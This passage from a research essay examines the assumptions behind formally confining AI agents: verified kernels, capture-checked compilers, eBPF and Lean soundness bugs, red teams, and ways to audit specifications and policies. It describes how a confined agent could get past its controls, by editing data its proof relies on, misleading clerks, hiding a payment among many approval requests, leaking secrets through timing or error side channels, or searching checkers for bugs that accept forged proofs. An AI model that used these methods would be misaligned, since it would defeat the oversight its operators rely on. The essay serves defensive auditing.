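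It is debatable which of seL4's assumptions such an attack violates. The processor's final results can match its manual, so in one sense the hardware is correct. But the confidentiality proof describes what a program can read and leaves out how long a read takes, and the attacker infers the secret from that time.

Researchers working on seL4 have since designed and begun to verify *time protection*, which divides caches between programs and clears other shared parts of the processor when it switches from one program to another. This requires hardware that lets the kernel divide or clear everything that could hold traces of a program's activity, so it depends partly on processor makers. Alhindi's 2026 description still places timing channels outside seL4's proofs.

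### What a confined agent takes for granted

Agents add further assumptions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists four ways they make the classical theory of run-time monitors harder to apply: software may misjudge whether a rule's conditions hold, effects may be irreversible, actions can carry unlimited data, and untrusted text can steer the agent. For the invoice agent, seven assumptions matter most.

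| Assumption | How it could be false | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Data carry the right labels | A request includes a stranger's text but counts as the user's own words | The user, or whoever writes the labelling code |
| The trusted helper model keeps no memory | It repeats a secret from one request when answering another | The model's provider or operator |
| The payee register is true | An entry gives a thief's account | A supplier, a clerk, a fraudster or the agent |
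| Approvers read what they approve | A manager clicks "yes" without looking | The manager, or an agent that sends too many requests |
| The network is as described | A supposedly closed network has a route to the internet | Network staff or a hosting company |
| The set of agents is fixed | A tool starts another agent | A developer, a software vendor or the agent |
| Timing reveals nothing | The length of a delay depends on a secret | The agent, or whoever writes its tools |

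TACIT lets the agent's code query the helper model about a confidential invoice inside the `Classified` wrapper. If the helper retains the invoice between requests, the code can later query it outside the wrapper and receive the same details as plain text, and the compiler would accept both requests.

A company also needs to check that its assumptions can all be true together. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that in classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the company assumes that every supplier has exactly one account and also that Acme, a supplier, has two. A checker could then correctly accept a proof that no payment will ever go wrong. Consistent assumptions can still be false. Software can monitor some of them, such as those about response times and permissions, but claims about people's motives may be hard to check directly.

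### Accident and change over time

Some assumptions fail by accident, often because somebody misconfigures a system or misunderstands how it works. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI models reach real systems, as Anthropic reported that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Alhindi's prototype shows how easily a network restriction can depend on software outside the proof. The emulator QEMU, not the verified kernel, restricts the agents to one network address. A relay outside the kernel also holds the key to the language-model service and has access to every conversation.

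Other assumptions start out true and become false. For example, a supplier changes banks, a model provider adds a memory feature, or a software vendor puts an agent inside a tool that used to be an ordinary program. Alhindi checks a whole team of agents before it starts, which requires a fixed list of agents. seL4 can also support teams that create new agents while running, but then no single policy file can be read in advance, and the analysis has to follow every change.

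Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, distinguish records of past events from claims about the present. "The supplier confirmed this account on 3 March" stays true whatever happens later, but "This account belongs to the supplier" may stop being true. Authentication also establishes only where a report came from, not whether it is accurate, so a message from a supplier's real mailbox proves little if a thief has taken over the mailbox.

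An expiry date can limit how long a system relies on old information. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a hotel promises to hold a room until a stated time, after which the system no longer assumes that the room is available. The company could similarly require someone to reconfirm each supplier's account every 90 days, but an account could still change hands the day after a confirmation.

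Small risks of change add up. Suppose each of the seven assumptions independently has a 1% chance per month of becoming false without anyone noticing. The chance that all seven still hold after a year is

0.99⁸⁴ ≈ 43%

The figures are invented, but they show why a careful review at launch gives less assurance as time passes.

### Assumptions the agent can make false

An agent can also change the facts that its own proof relies on, as Alhindi's coordinator did when it altered the payee register. Most verified software doesn't have this problem. CompCert, for instance, has no way to change the processor it runs on. The nearest parallel is a hostile program running on a verified kernel. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which violates the kernel proof's assumption that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer works only on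 vulnerable memory chips, whereas an agent may be able to make an assumption false using only the tools its job requires.

Ciliberto and colleagues work through this problem in detail. In their system, the agent attaches a proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof shows that it keeps an agreed contract. One contract limits total spending to a budget B. For each payment j, let rⱼ be the limit in the Airlock's ledger, uⱼ the limit the payment provider has issued, and aⱼ the amount charged. The system assumes that

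aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Adding up all the payments gives Σaⱼ ≤ Σrⱼ. The proofs attached to the calls ensure that Σrⱼ ≤ B, so the charges stay within the budget.

Suppose the budget is €10,000 and the ledger has reserved €9,000. If the agent gets hold of the payment key and orders another €5,000 directly, the ledger still shows €9,000. Every proof about the ledger remains valid, but charges could reach €14,000.

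Ciliberto and colleagues assume *isolation*, meaning that the agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock has checked. They prove that, under isolation, the other assumptions about the tools need to be justified only once and hold for every agent, including a hostile one. Without isolation, the builders could try to model everything the agent might do outside the Airlock, but if the agent could break the budget during any call, no call would be provably safe and the Airlock would have to refuse them all.

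They conclude that none of their assumptions depends on the agent. This is true of the assumptions' wording, but isolation must still withstand whatever the agent tries. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way around it, as with Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity.

People are a harder problem because the agent can influence them through permitted calls. Suppose the proof assumes that clerks phone a supplier before changing its account. The agent emails a clerk to say that a colleague has already phoned, and the clerk changes the account without phoning. The email went through the Airlock, so isolation held, but the assumption about clerks is now false.

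Approval has a similar weakness. Tallam and Miller describe *prompt fatigue*, in which people who see too many security warnings approve them without reading. They suggest asking for confirmation only when an action carries some risk. That would help with ordinary use, but an agent under an attacker's control could split one payment into fifty small ones and hide a payment to the wrong account among them. The company could limit the number of approval requests per day and have the enforcement layer, not the agent, write the description that the manager sees.

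### Side channels

Assumptions about timing belong partly to this group, because an agent can leak a secret by choosing actions whose duration depends on it. TACIT's guarantee does not cover such side channels. An error message can also be a side channel. Tallam and Miller note that if a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, anyone who sees whether it failed learns one bit about the secret.

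Repeated runs can reveal much more. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. A program could fail if the code is above 4,999, and each later run could halve the remaining range. Fourteen runs are enough to identify any of the 10,000 codes, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

Besides returning errors as ordinary values, as TACIT does, Tallam and Miller propose making successful and failed runs take equal time and denying untrusted code access to precise clocks. Programs can also pad each operation to the longest time it could take, but this can make them much slower. If most invoices take two seconds to process and the slowest takes a minute, every invoice has to take a minute. Many companies would find it more practical to keep their most valuable secrets away from the agent.

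### A year-long test

Companies could learn how often these assumptions fail by studying confined agents in real use for at least a year. Before launch, the builders would write down every assumption their guarantee depends on. Outside inspectors would check each one on unannounced dates. For every failure, they would record whether the assumption was false from the start, it became false later, or the agent made it false, and whether the failure could have caused harm.

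The inspectors would also need copies of these systems with fake money and with staff who had agreed to take part. There they could run weaker and stronger models under the same rules and instruct each one to make any one of the assumptions false. If the stronger models succeeded no more often, that would support the claim that the assumptions don't depend on the agent. If they succeeded more often, the company would have to repeat the assessment whenever it changed models, even though the proof would not need to change.

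After each failure, the inspectors would check whether the false assumption had been on the builders' list. If a high share of failures came from unlisted assumptions, that would support the critics of formal confinement. A year without such failures would be only modest reassurance, since the Needham–Schroeder protocol was 17 years old when Lowe published his attack on it.

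## Whether a checker withstands an agent that looks for its errors

Long use without trouble is also weak evidence that a checker is reliable. The earlier invented figures included a 0.1% yearly chance of a checker error, far below the other terms in the union bound. That may be reasonable when a company's own engineers write the program, because they don't want the checker to accept a bad one. But a confined agent may write the program, or even the proof. If an attacker controls the agent, or if training has taught it to get its work accepted by any means, it may look for the checker's errors.

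### How a search changes a small risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a compiler has a gap, meaning that it accepts some program that breaks its rules. Suppose also that only one action sequence in a million triggers the gap, and that the agent carries out 10,000 tasks with one sequence each. If the gap exists, an agent that isn't looking for it will meet it with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

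Since the gap has only a 10% chance of existing, the overall probability is about 0.1%. Now suppose the agent searches, and would find an existing gap half the time. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

This is fifty times as high, with the same compiler and the same tasks. In the earlier example, the limit on the company's yearly risk would rise from 9.1% to 14%, the same as for the unverified program. (A search would make the unverified program riskier too, so the proof would still help.)

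Under the same assumptions, a clean record is weak evidence that no gap exists. By Bayes' rule, 10,000 tasks without incident lower the chance of a gap from 10% to 9.9%. A single search with a 50% chance of finding an existing gap lowers it from 10% to 5.3% if it finds nothing.

Moon and Varshney's theorem holds however capable the agent is, but the agent's chance of finding a gap depends on its ability, its budget and how much it can practise. A company could raise an alarm when the compiler rejects many programs in a row, since at most 7.9% of programs in TACIT's customer-service tests needed a second attempt. The alarm would miss an attacker who used the same public compiler to search for a gap on another computer and then submitted only the finished program.

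### Type systems that met hostile programs

Java's type system had to withstand hostile programs almost from the start, because web browsers in the mid-1990s ran small Java programs from any site a user visited. In 1996, the Princeton researchers Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach reported several security holes. One was in the bytecode verifier, which checks compiled Java code before it runs. The verifier accepted some code that the language's rules forbade. A year later, Vijay Saraswat of AT&T showed that Java could confuse two different classes with the same name if separate parts of a program had loaded them. Java's designers later added checks that the name referred to the same class in both parts.

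*Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presents short programs that turn a value of any type into any other type without a cast. The programs exploit null, the placeholder for a missing value. The Java and Scala compilers sometimes treat the existence of a value as proof of a relationship between two types, and null can stand in for that value even when the relationship is false. The Java examples rely on a feature that programmers had been using since 2004. Hardly anyone would write such a program by accident, so ordinary use is poor at exposing this kind of error.

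The examples did not show a flaw in the Java Virtual Machine, the software that runs compiled Java and Scala programs. The virtual machine does its own checks and stops a program that tries to use a value as the wrong type. TACIT can't rely on this second check for its most important rule. The compiler discards capture sets after checking them, so the virtual machine would run a file-writing function that the compiler had wrongly accepted as pure.

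### What a proof about Scala's core covers

Odersky and colleagues point out that capability safety requires ordinary type safety, since a false type could hide a capability. TACIT's safe mode therefore compiles agent code with "explicit nulls", a setting that stops null from counting as a value of ordinary types. This addresses the cause of Amin and Tate's examples, but it doesn't rule out other combinations of features with the same effect.

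The machine-checked proofs behind capture checking concern a *core calculus*, a miniature language with few enough rules that researchers can prove a property of every program written in it. For capture checking, the property is roughly that running a piece of code uses only capabilities in the capture set the rules give that code.

Researchers choose what to leave out of such a calculus. Formal models of Java and Scala had mostly omitted null because it seemed irrelevant to the questions under study, so proofs about those models could be correct and still miss Amin and Tate's programs. A proof about the core of the Scala that TACIT uses would still leave several other layers to trust.

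| Layer | What has to be right | An error that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Features outside the core | They don't undermine the core's rules when combined with it | Two harmless features together give a value a false type |
| Compiler | It infers and compares capture sets as the rules require | It skips a comparison in one rare case |
| Safe mode | It bans every feature that can hide a capability | The list of banned features omits one |
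| Standard library | The functions that safe mode assumes to be safe have no hidden effects | A function treated as pure writes to a log |
| Runtime | It runs the program that the compiler checked | A later optimisation changes what the program does |

Capture checking is still an experimental feature of Scala, so few people have had a reason to attack it. But a proof about the core is useful because it shows that the basic design can work, so engineers can repair an error in one of these layers without starting again.

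### Checking machine code in a browser

Google's Native Client let web pages run machine code inside a browser. Before the code ran, a checker of fewer than 600 program statements was meant to reject any code that could leave its own area of memory. The rules were simple, but x86 instructions vary in length and have many odd forms. If the checker decodes an instruction differently from the processor, it can accept code that does something forbidden. Google invited outsiders to attack the system in a 2009 contest, and the entrants found flaws despite the checker's small size.

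In 2012, Greg Morrisett and colleagues published RockSalt, a smaller and faster checker for the same job. They generated most of it from a formal description of the instructions, and they used the proof assistant now called Rocq to prove that any code it accepts stays within its limits. The proof depends on their model of the processor, which they tested against real processors on millions of instructions. RockSalt therefore removed most of the risk of a mistake in the checker's logic, but the model could still be wrong.

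### The eBPF verifier in Linux

Linux faces a harder version of this problem. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the operating system's kernel, for example to filter network traffic, and a *verifier* in the kernel decides whether each program is safe to run. For every value in the program, the verifier keeps a description of what the value could be, such as "between 2 and 6". If the program adds 10, the description becomes "between 12 and 16". Let γ(a) be the set of values that a description a allows. A rule g for updating descriptions is sound for an operation f if

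f(γ(a₁), γ(a₂)) ⊆ γ(g(a₁, a₂))

The new description must allow every result that could occur. If it left one out, the verifier could approve a program that reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

Researchers have verified some of these rules, and Linux has adopted part of their work. Linux 6.18, for instance, includes the multiplication rule described in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026). But proofs have to keep up with changes to the verifier. *SafeBPF* (2024) reported that the verifier had more than doubled in size in four years and had no formal specification. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) described a full investigation of the verifier's soundness as an open research problem.

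A verification project called Agni has since proved the rules for arithmetic and jumps sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, explain what those proofs assumed. Suppose a value is always 15 and a branch runs only if the value is 10 or less. The branch can never run, but an older version of the verifier could miss this and produce the impossible description "at least 15 and at most 10". Agni's theorem covers only values that can occur. No value can occur on this branch, so the theorem holds trivially and places no limit on what the verifier does next.

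Such contradictions occurred in Linux for more than three years. They made the verifier reject safe programs, and in one incident a whole cluster of servers lost networking after a restart. Vishwanathan and colleagues don't report that the contradictions made it accept unsafe programs. Their repair detects the contradiction and skips the impossible branch, which reduces speed by 1.48% on average. This gap in what the proof covered made systems less reliable but, as far as anyone knows, not less safe.

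*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examines flaws collected from Linux repairs, automated test reports and public vulnerability records. Most were in the runtime, where accepted programs interact with the rest of the kernel, and fewer were in the verifier or the compiler that follows it. However, the automated tester Syzkaller reached code in all three components in Linux 5.10 and found mainly a narrow group of runtime failures. A tester can run a line of code many times without trying the unusual combination that breaks it, so the verifier's lower count may partly reflect how people searched.

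### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

The verifier also rejects safe programs because its descriptions are crude. Suppose a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes u bytes, the second starts at byte u and takes at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. But the verifier tracks the second record's start and length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600.

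Research systems solve this by letting the user supply a proof, much as in Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code. The verifier writes down a condition

φ = P ∧ ¬C

where P describes the path through the program and C is the safety requirement. If no values can make φ true, the program is safe on that path. An outside program does the hard work of finding a proof of this, and a checker inside the kernel only has to confirm it.

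Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 previously unknown bugs while formalising one such checker. The checker has about 5,000 lines of unverified C, although it is part of a system meant to reduce what people have to trust. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. For some proof steps, it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. Other bugs made the kernel access memory outside the permitted area. Cai and colleagues confirmed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted.

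Keel, the replacement checker, comes with proofs that it accepts a user's proof only when φ is impossible, that it makes no memory errors, and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input. It checks proofs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Users still have to trust the compiler, the models of C and of the kernel's functions, and the eBPF verifier that writes φ. If the verifier wrote the wrong condition, Keel would still check the user's proof against that condition.

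### Errors in translation tools and proof assistants

Many verification projects translate a program into another language before proving anything about it, which creates one more place for errors. hax, the tool used for libcrux, turns Rust into the proof language F* in 35 phases, and Kobeissi describes three kinds of gap in it:

- the translation changes the meaning of the program
- the tool assumes that certain operations exist without stating what their results must be
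- programmers can insert facts that nobody has proved

Kobeissi wrote five cryptographic programs to demonstrate these gaps. Each had a security flaw, yet compiled, passed its functional tests and went through hax without a warning. In one, hax translated the code faithfully, but the F* model could not express the property that mattered. These demonstrations don't show that any published library has such flaws. The gaps are more worrying when an agent writes the Rust, because it could write programs like these.

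Proof assistants have the strongest reputation of all checkers. In May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero wrote in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that because Lean's kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". (The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes the final check, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) That summer, people found a series of errors in Lean's kernel.

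The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had easier ways to cheat. Lean recommends checking suspicious proofs with a separate tool called comparator, which this bug did not affect.

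A bug that Lean fixed six days later did affect comparator. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated type definition. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in an account quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Lean's normal front end catches this mistake. People writing ordinary proofs would therefore never have run into it.

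The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that had an unrelated bug. In the earlier calculation, if an agent searching for errors has a 5% chance of getting past one checker, it has a 0.25% chance of getting past two independent ones. But checkers are seldom fully independent. For example, lean4lean, another checker, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code from Lean.

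By 10 August, Lean had fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing with AI. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports an error outside the kernel, in Lean's handling of text, that made a nonsensical proof look checked.

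Rocq had errors as well. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705* and OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) each describe a flaw in its guard checker, which is meant to ensure that recursive functions eventually finish. Without this check, a function that never finishes could serve as a "proof" of any statement.

These bugs cast little doubt on theorems that people proved in good faith, but they show that a kernel's acceptance of a proof is a weaker guarantee when the author may be trying to get a false proof accepted. They also suggest that a figure of 0.1% a year would have been far too low for an agent searching for such bugs in mid-2026, at least against a single checker.

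### A red team on a verified kernel

The best evidence on the other side comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers used formal methods to protect a small quadcopter and then Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to try to break in. In 2013, before the researchers had changed anything, the red team gained enough control over the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

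The researchers then moved the helicopter's mission software onto seL4 and divided it into partitions. One partition held the code that communicated with the ground and with the flight computer, and another ran the camera on ordinary Linux. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter and failed. The team then received access to the camera's partition but could not break out of it. The result was the same in a flight with test pilots on board.

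The conditions favoured the attackers. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had the source code and documents and took part in design meetings. They tested the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they also had root access in the camera's partition, which gave them full control of the Linux system there. The quadcopter later survived attacks by hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list.

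The guarantee had limits, though. The seL4 proofs leave out timing channels, and the quadcopter's design did not cover radio jamming or attempts to overload the radio link. The networking code was ordinary C, and encryption was meant to keep a compromise there from producing false commands. The argument connecting the proofs to the security of the whole vehicle was informal.

seL4 faces a different task from TACIT's compiler. It checks requests as a program runs and doesn't have to decide in advance whether the program is safe. The attackers therefore had to find a fault in a small set of kernel calls, or in the few connections between partitions, instead of somewhere in a whole programming language. The exercise supports narrow, verified boundaries much more than it supports checkers in general. Even for those, a few weeks of work by one human team can't settle what many copies of a capable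 AI model might find in a year.

### Defenders can search too

Much of the recent evidence against checkers comes from people who were trying to improve them. Hulin and Trail of Bits used AI models to find bugs in checkers, and OpenAI reported what its testing found. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" one hour after receiving the report. AI can also help write proofs about the checkers themselves, which would remove whole classes of errors at once.

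Defenders have an advantage if they search for errors before the agent does. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a gap exists and that each search would find it half the time. If the searches were independent, four failures would lower the probability to about 0.7%. Four runs of the same model are not independent, because they may all miss the same gap. Failed searches are also less reassuring if the confined agent is more capable than any model the defenders used. And a repair protects only the companies that install it, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed.

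Training may produce agents that look for a checker's errors, even without an outside attacker. Developers often reward models when Lean accepts their proofs, and a model can earn that reward by exploiting a bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet about the consequences between Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods. Max expects models to learn to exploit such bugs and notes that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have been found this way, though nobody outside the company seems to know.

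They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to expose. Thomas, who also expects more soundness bugs, is betting that this won't happen. He argues that Lean users can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and that a trick designed to get past the kernel will usually look odd in at least one of them. This is a good argument for a famous theorem, which many people will examine, but it is much weaker for a company using TACIT, because the compiler checks a typical program in under a second and the program then runs without anyone reading it.

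### A contest with planted errors

Researchers could plant errors in checkers to measure how well they withstand an agent that looks for them. They would take several checkers, some with proofs of their own correctness and some without, and secretly add an error to some copies of each. The errors would be new, because models may have read about old, repaired bugs. The researchers would then give weaker and stronger models the same budget and instruct them to get the checkers to accept a forbidden program or a false proof.

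The share of planted errors that a model finds is an estimate of its success rate, which the calculation above assumed to be one half. If a model finds 90% of the planted errors and no others, the chance that a gap remains falls from 10% to about 1.1%, assuming real gaps are no harder to find than planted ones. That assumption is doubtful, because easy errors are likely to be repaired first.

The contest should be repeated with each new generation of models, after the developers have fixed every error found so far. If new models kept finding the planted errors but found no new ones in the verified checkers, defenders could reasonably treat checker errors as a small risk. If every generation found new errors in the verified checkers, that would mean the last term in the union bound depends on the agent.

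## How the gaps can be audited

Auditors can test specifications, as well as checkers, by planting errors. They put a deliberate fault into a program that has passed its proof, then run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out that fault. Software engineers call this *mutation testing* and the altered programs *mutants*.

### Testing a specification by breaking the program

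An auditor could make three mutants of the invoice agent's enforcement layer. One never checks the supplier register, a second compares only the last four digits of the account number, and a third skips the lookup for foreign payments. If the specification requires every payment order to name an account on the register, the checker should reject all three. If the specification is vacuous because it covers only a label that the payment tool never uses, all three pass, and the auditor discovers the mistake even if they missed it when reading the specification.

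*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates this method for Dafny, the language that Moon and Varshney used. IronSpec, a framework from 2024, instead makes the specification stricter and checks whether the program still satisfies it. If it does, the original specification may have been weaker than its writers intended. IronSpec also lets people write small proofs that work like unit tests, showing for example that a specification accepts a payment to Acme's registered account and rejects one to a stranger's. Its developers tried these methods on 14 specifications, eight of them small examples such as sorting a list. They found ten errors in the other six, which came from real verified systems, with at least one error in each system.

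Someone has to examine every surviving mutant, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Mutation also starts from existing code. No mutant of the payment code would have exposed the danger in Alhindi's accounts-payable team, which came from an agent that could edit the register.

AI-written specifications need a further check. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language model writes a formal specification of some eligibility conditions, and another writes a program that should satisfy it. Agreement between the program and the specification is meant to be evidence that both models interpreted the conditions correctly. But the second model can bypass this test by writing a program that calls the first model's specification, so an audit searches the code for such calls and discounts those cases. Agreement without such calls is still limited evidence, since both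 models may misinterpret a sentence in the same way.

### Three gates and an empty list

Moon and Varshney put their AI-written specifications through three tests, or gates, before the final proof. They adapted the third from IronSpec.

1. **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the proof's main invariant, the statement that every step must preserve, down to a requirement that the data be well formed. It also empties the supporting lemmas. The proof should now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demanded almost nothing.
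3. **Discrimination.** A language model adds a plausible mistake to the proof file, and the proof should fail again.

A specification that constrained nothing passed all three. The reason is easiest to see in a version for the invoice agent. Suppose people have written a template in advance, with a list called `paid` for the accounts that the framework has paid and a rule about it:

∀ a ∈ paid: a ∈ register

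The trouble then develops as follows:

1. The application turns out to keep its payments under another name, `transfers`.
2. A language model that can read the application's code notices the mismatch. It writes a formal model of the application that never adds anything to `paid`.
3. The list is empty at the start and stays empty, so the rule holds in every state.
4. Dafny accepts the proof, which is valid.
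5. The second and third gates damage the part of the proof about how the framework moves from step to step. That part was sound, so the damage makes the proof fail, as it should. Neither gate checks whether `paid` ever contains anything.

This happened with an application that looks up documents before answering questions, in a run where Moon and Varshney had deliberately removed a safeguard. The safeguard normally hides the code from the model that writes the safety property, so the model sees only the interface and the template. With the safeguard in place, the model used the template's field as a stand-in for the application's own, and the rule did constrain something. The safeguard was meant to stop the model from writing specifications that merely redescribe the code, so it was partly luck that it also protected against empty fields.

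Moon and Varshney propose a *template-fitness check*, which would confirm before the final proof that each safety rule applies to something that can occur. For the invoice agent, it would require

∃ reachable state s: paid(s) ≠ ∅

One sample run containing a payment would satisfy this check. The check seems worth adding, but it could still miss a model that records domestic payments and omits foreign ones, so an auditor should ask for a sample run for each kind of effect. Somebody also has to act on the result. AWS's coverage report for aws-c-common showed that a check never ran, but the mistake stayed in place.

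### Asking a solver for a forbidden payment

Policies are usually short enough for a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula or establishes that none exist. Suppose the company permits a payment x in three cases:

allow(x) = (reg ∧ amount ≤ 10,000) ∨ (reg ∧ approvals ≥ 2) ∨ (refund ∧ amount ≤ 500)

Here reg means that the payee's account is on the register. The company wants every payee to be on the register and every payment above €10,000 to have two approvals. A payment breaks these rules if

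bad(x) = ¬reg ∨ (amount > 10,000 ∧ approvals < 2)

The auditor asks the solver whether any permitted payment is bad:

∃x: allow(x) ∧ bad(x)

The first case cannot produce one, because its payments go to registered accounts and stay within €10,000. The second cannot either, because it requires a registered account and the two approvals. The third can, and the solver might return a €200 refund to an unregistered account. After the company adds reg to that case, the solver reports that no such payment exists, for any account and any amount. A test suite would have found this gap only if somebody had thought to test refunds.

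Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, applies such queries to OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox. Watson connects them with earlier proofs at Amazon Web Services about policies for its computing, access-control and storage services. An agent on a long task may request extra permissions, and a person who reviews dozens of requests will eventually miss something. The solver can instead compare each proposed policy with a maximum that people approved beforehand:

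∃x: candidate(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x)

In one OpenShell demonstration, the maximum lets an agent read any issue in a single software project. A request to read one issue falls within this maximum, but a request to read everything under the organisation's name exceeds it, and the prover returns an example of what the wider policy would allow.

The query covers only what somebody has modelled. An early version of OpenShell's containment check returned "unsupported" for policies with conditions on a request's parameters. Refusing to answer is the safe choice, but a bank may well receive the payee's account as a parameter, in which case this version could not have checked the register rule. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell is adopting Amazon's policy language Cedar partly because comparing Cedar policies is *decidable*, meaning that there is a procedure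 that always reaches an answer.

Auditors should also check that the policy permits what it should. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a similar solver-based tool, warns that an AI agent may fit a policy to the existing tests and fail badly in production. The translated airline policies that refused every cancellation had passed their tests in this way. A query for any cancellation the policy allowed would have returned no results, exposing the mistake.

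### What a query about one request misses

The corrected payment policy still allows two payments of €6,000 to the same supplier on the same day without approval. This problem needs a query about sequences of actions. The policy may also accept two approvals from the same manager, because the formula counts approvals and not people, so it needs a more detailed formula.

*Tether* proves such properties of its policy for coding agents. An auditor describes a bad state, and a language model looks either for a proof that no sequence of permitted actions can reach it or for a sequence that does. Lean checks the result, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the model. The developers proved that seven properties of a 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never enter the agent's context. For the invoice agent, a bad state could be any in which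 a supplier has received more than €10,000 in a day without two approvals.

Solvers need auditing too. Torlak (2026) notes in *SymCert* that small mistakes in translating a policy into a formula can silently invalidate the analysis and are hard to catch by testing. Amazon addresses this with a translator for Cedar that has correctness proofs in Lean.

A correct policy can also fail to load. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes a September 2026 GitHub notice that malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An easy test is to ask the live system every morning to make a forbidden payment of one cent to an unregistered account that the company owns, and confirm that it refuses.

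### Testing the glue code

After finding 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit called PK. It focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code, usually only a few hundred lines, and skips the proved code itself. Its tests duplicate and drop packets, interrupt disk operations and feed in awkward text.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses a check in an example client that was always true, a verifier that reported success when interrupted, and a crash when one server fell far behind the others. PK would probably detect a smaller share of the bugs in new systems, because the researchers designed it with these 16 in mind. A fairer test would use systems they had never seen.

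The same approach would suit the invoice agent. An auditor could put a line break in a reference field, discard the bank's confirmation after a payment, or start a script that tries to reach the bank directly. Each test takes minutes and targets a fault similar to one found in verified software.

### Comparing code with a formal model

Cedar's developers used another method, *differential testing*. They wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, while customers run a fast version written in Rust. A testing program generates random policies and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any disagreement. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes. Random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar, including parts that the model leaves out. These results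 show how much a project could miss if it proved a model correct but never compared it with the code. They don't show that testing is the better method, because the proofs and the tests checked different things.

*Tether* needs the same kind of comparison because its proofs are about abstract actions, such as "copy this file", and an unverified component has to infer these actions from what the agent's shell commands do. To test this component, the developers generated chains of file operations whose correct description they knew in advance, then carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method. For example, a copy might go through three programs in a row or through a special kernel transfer. If the inferred actions led to a different decision or different labels than the correct description did, the component had missed something.

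They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack the system in ten tasks, trying to send out a sensitive file or change a protected one. Early versions of Tether had gaps, such as overlooking *hard links*, which give one file several names. After repairs, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The same model screened the attacks and discarded any that used features outside Tether's scope, such as background processes. The 0% therefore applies only to one attacking model and to the actions that Tether tries to track. The drop is good evidence that auditing improved the system, but weaker evidence about what a stronger attacker would find.

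### Models that AI agents write from code

Few companies have a formal model of their glue code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write such a model from the source code. A model checker then searches the model for states that break an *invariant*, a statement that should always be true. For the invoice agent's payment wrapper, the invariant could be that the company pays each invoice at most once. The search would soon find the double payment that follows a lost confirmation from the bank.

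Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems, including MongoDB and several other widely used ones, and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reproduced all 249 in the running code. They have reported 89 to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading the code and building the models. A run takes about 1.5 to 10 hours, whereas members of the same team previously spent months writing such models by hand.

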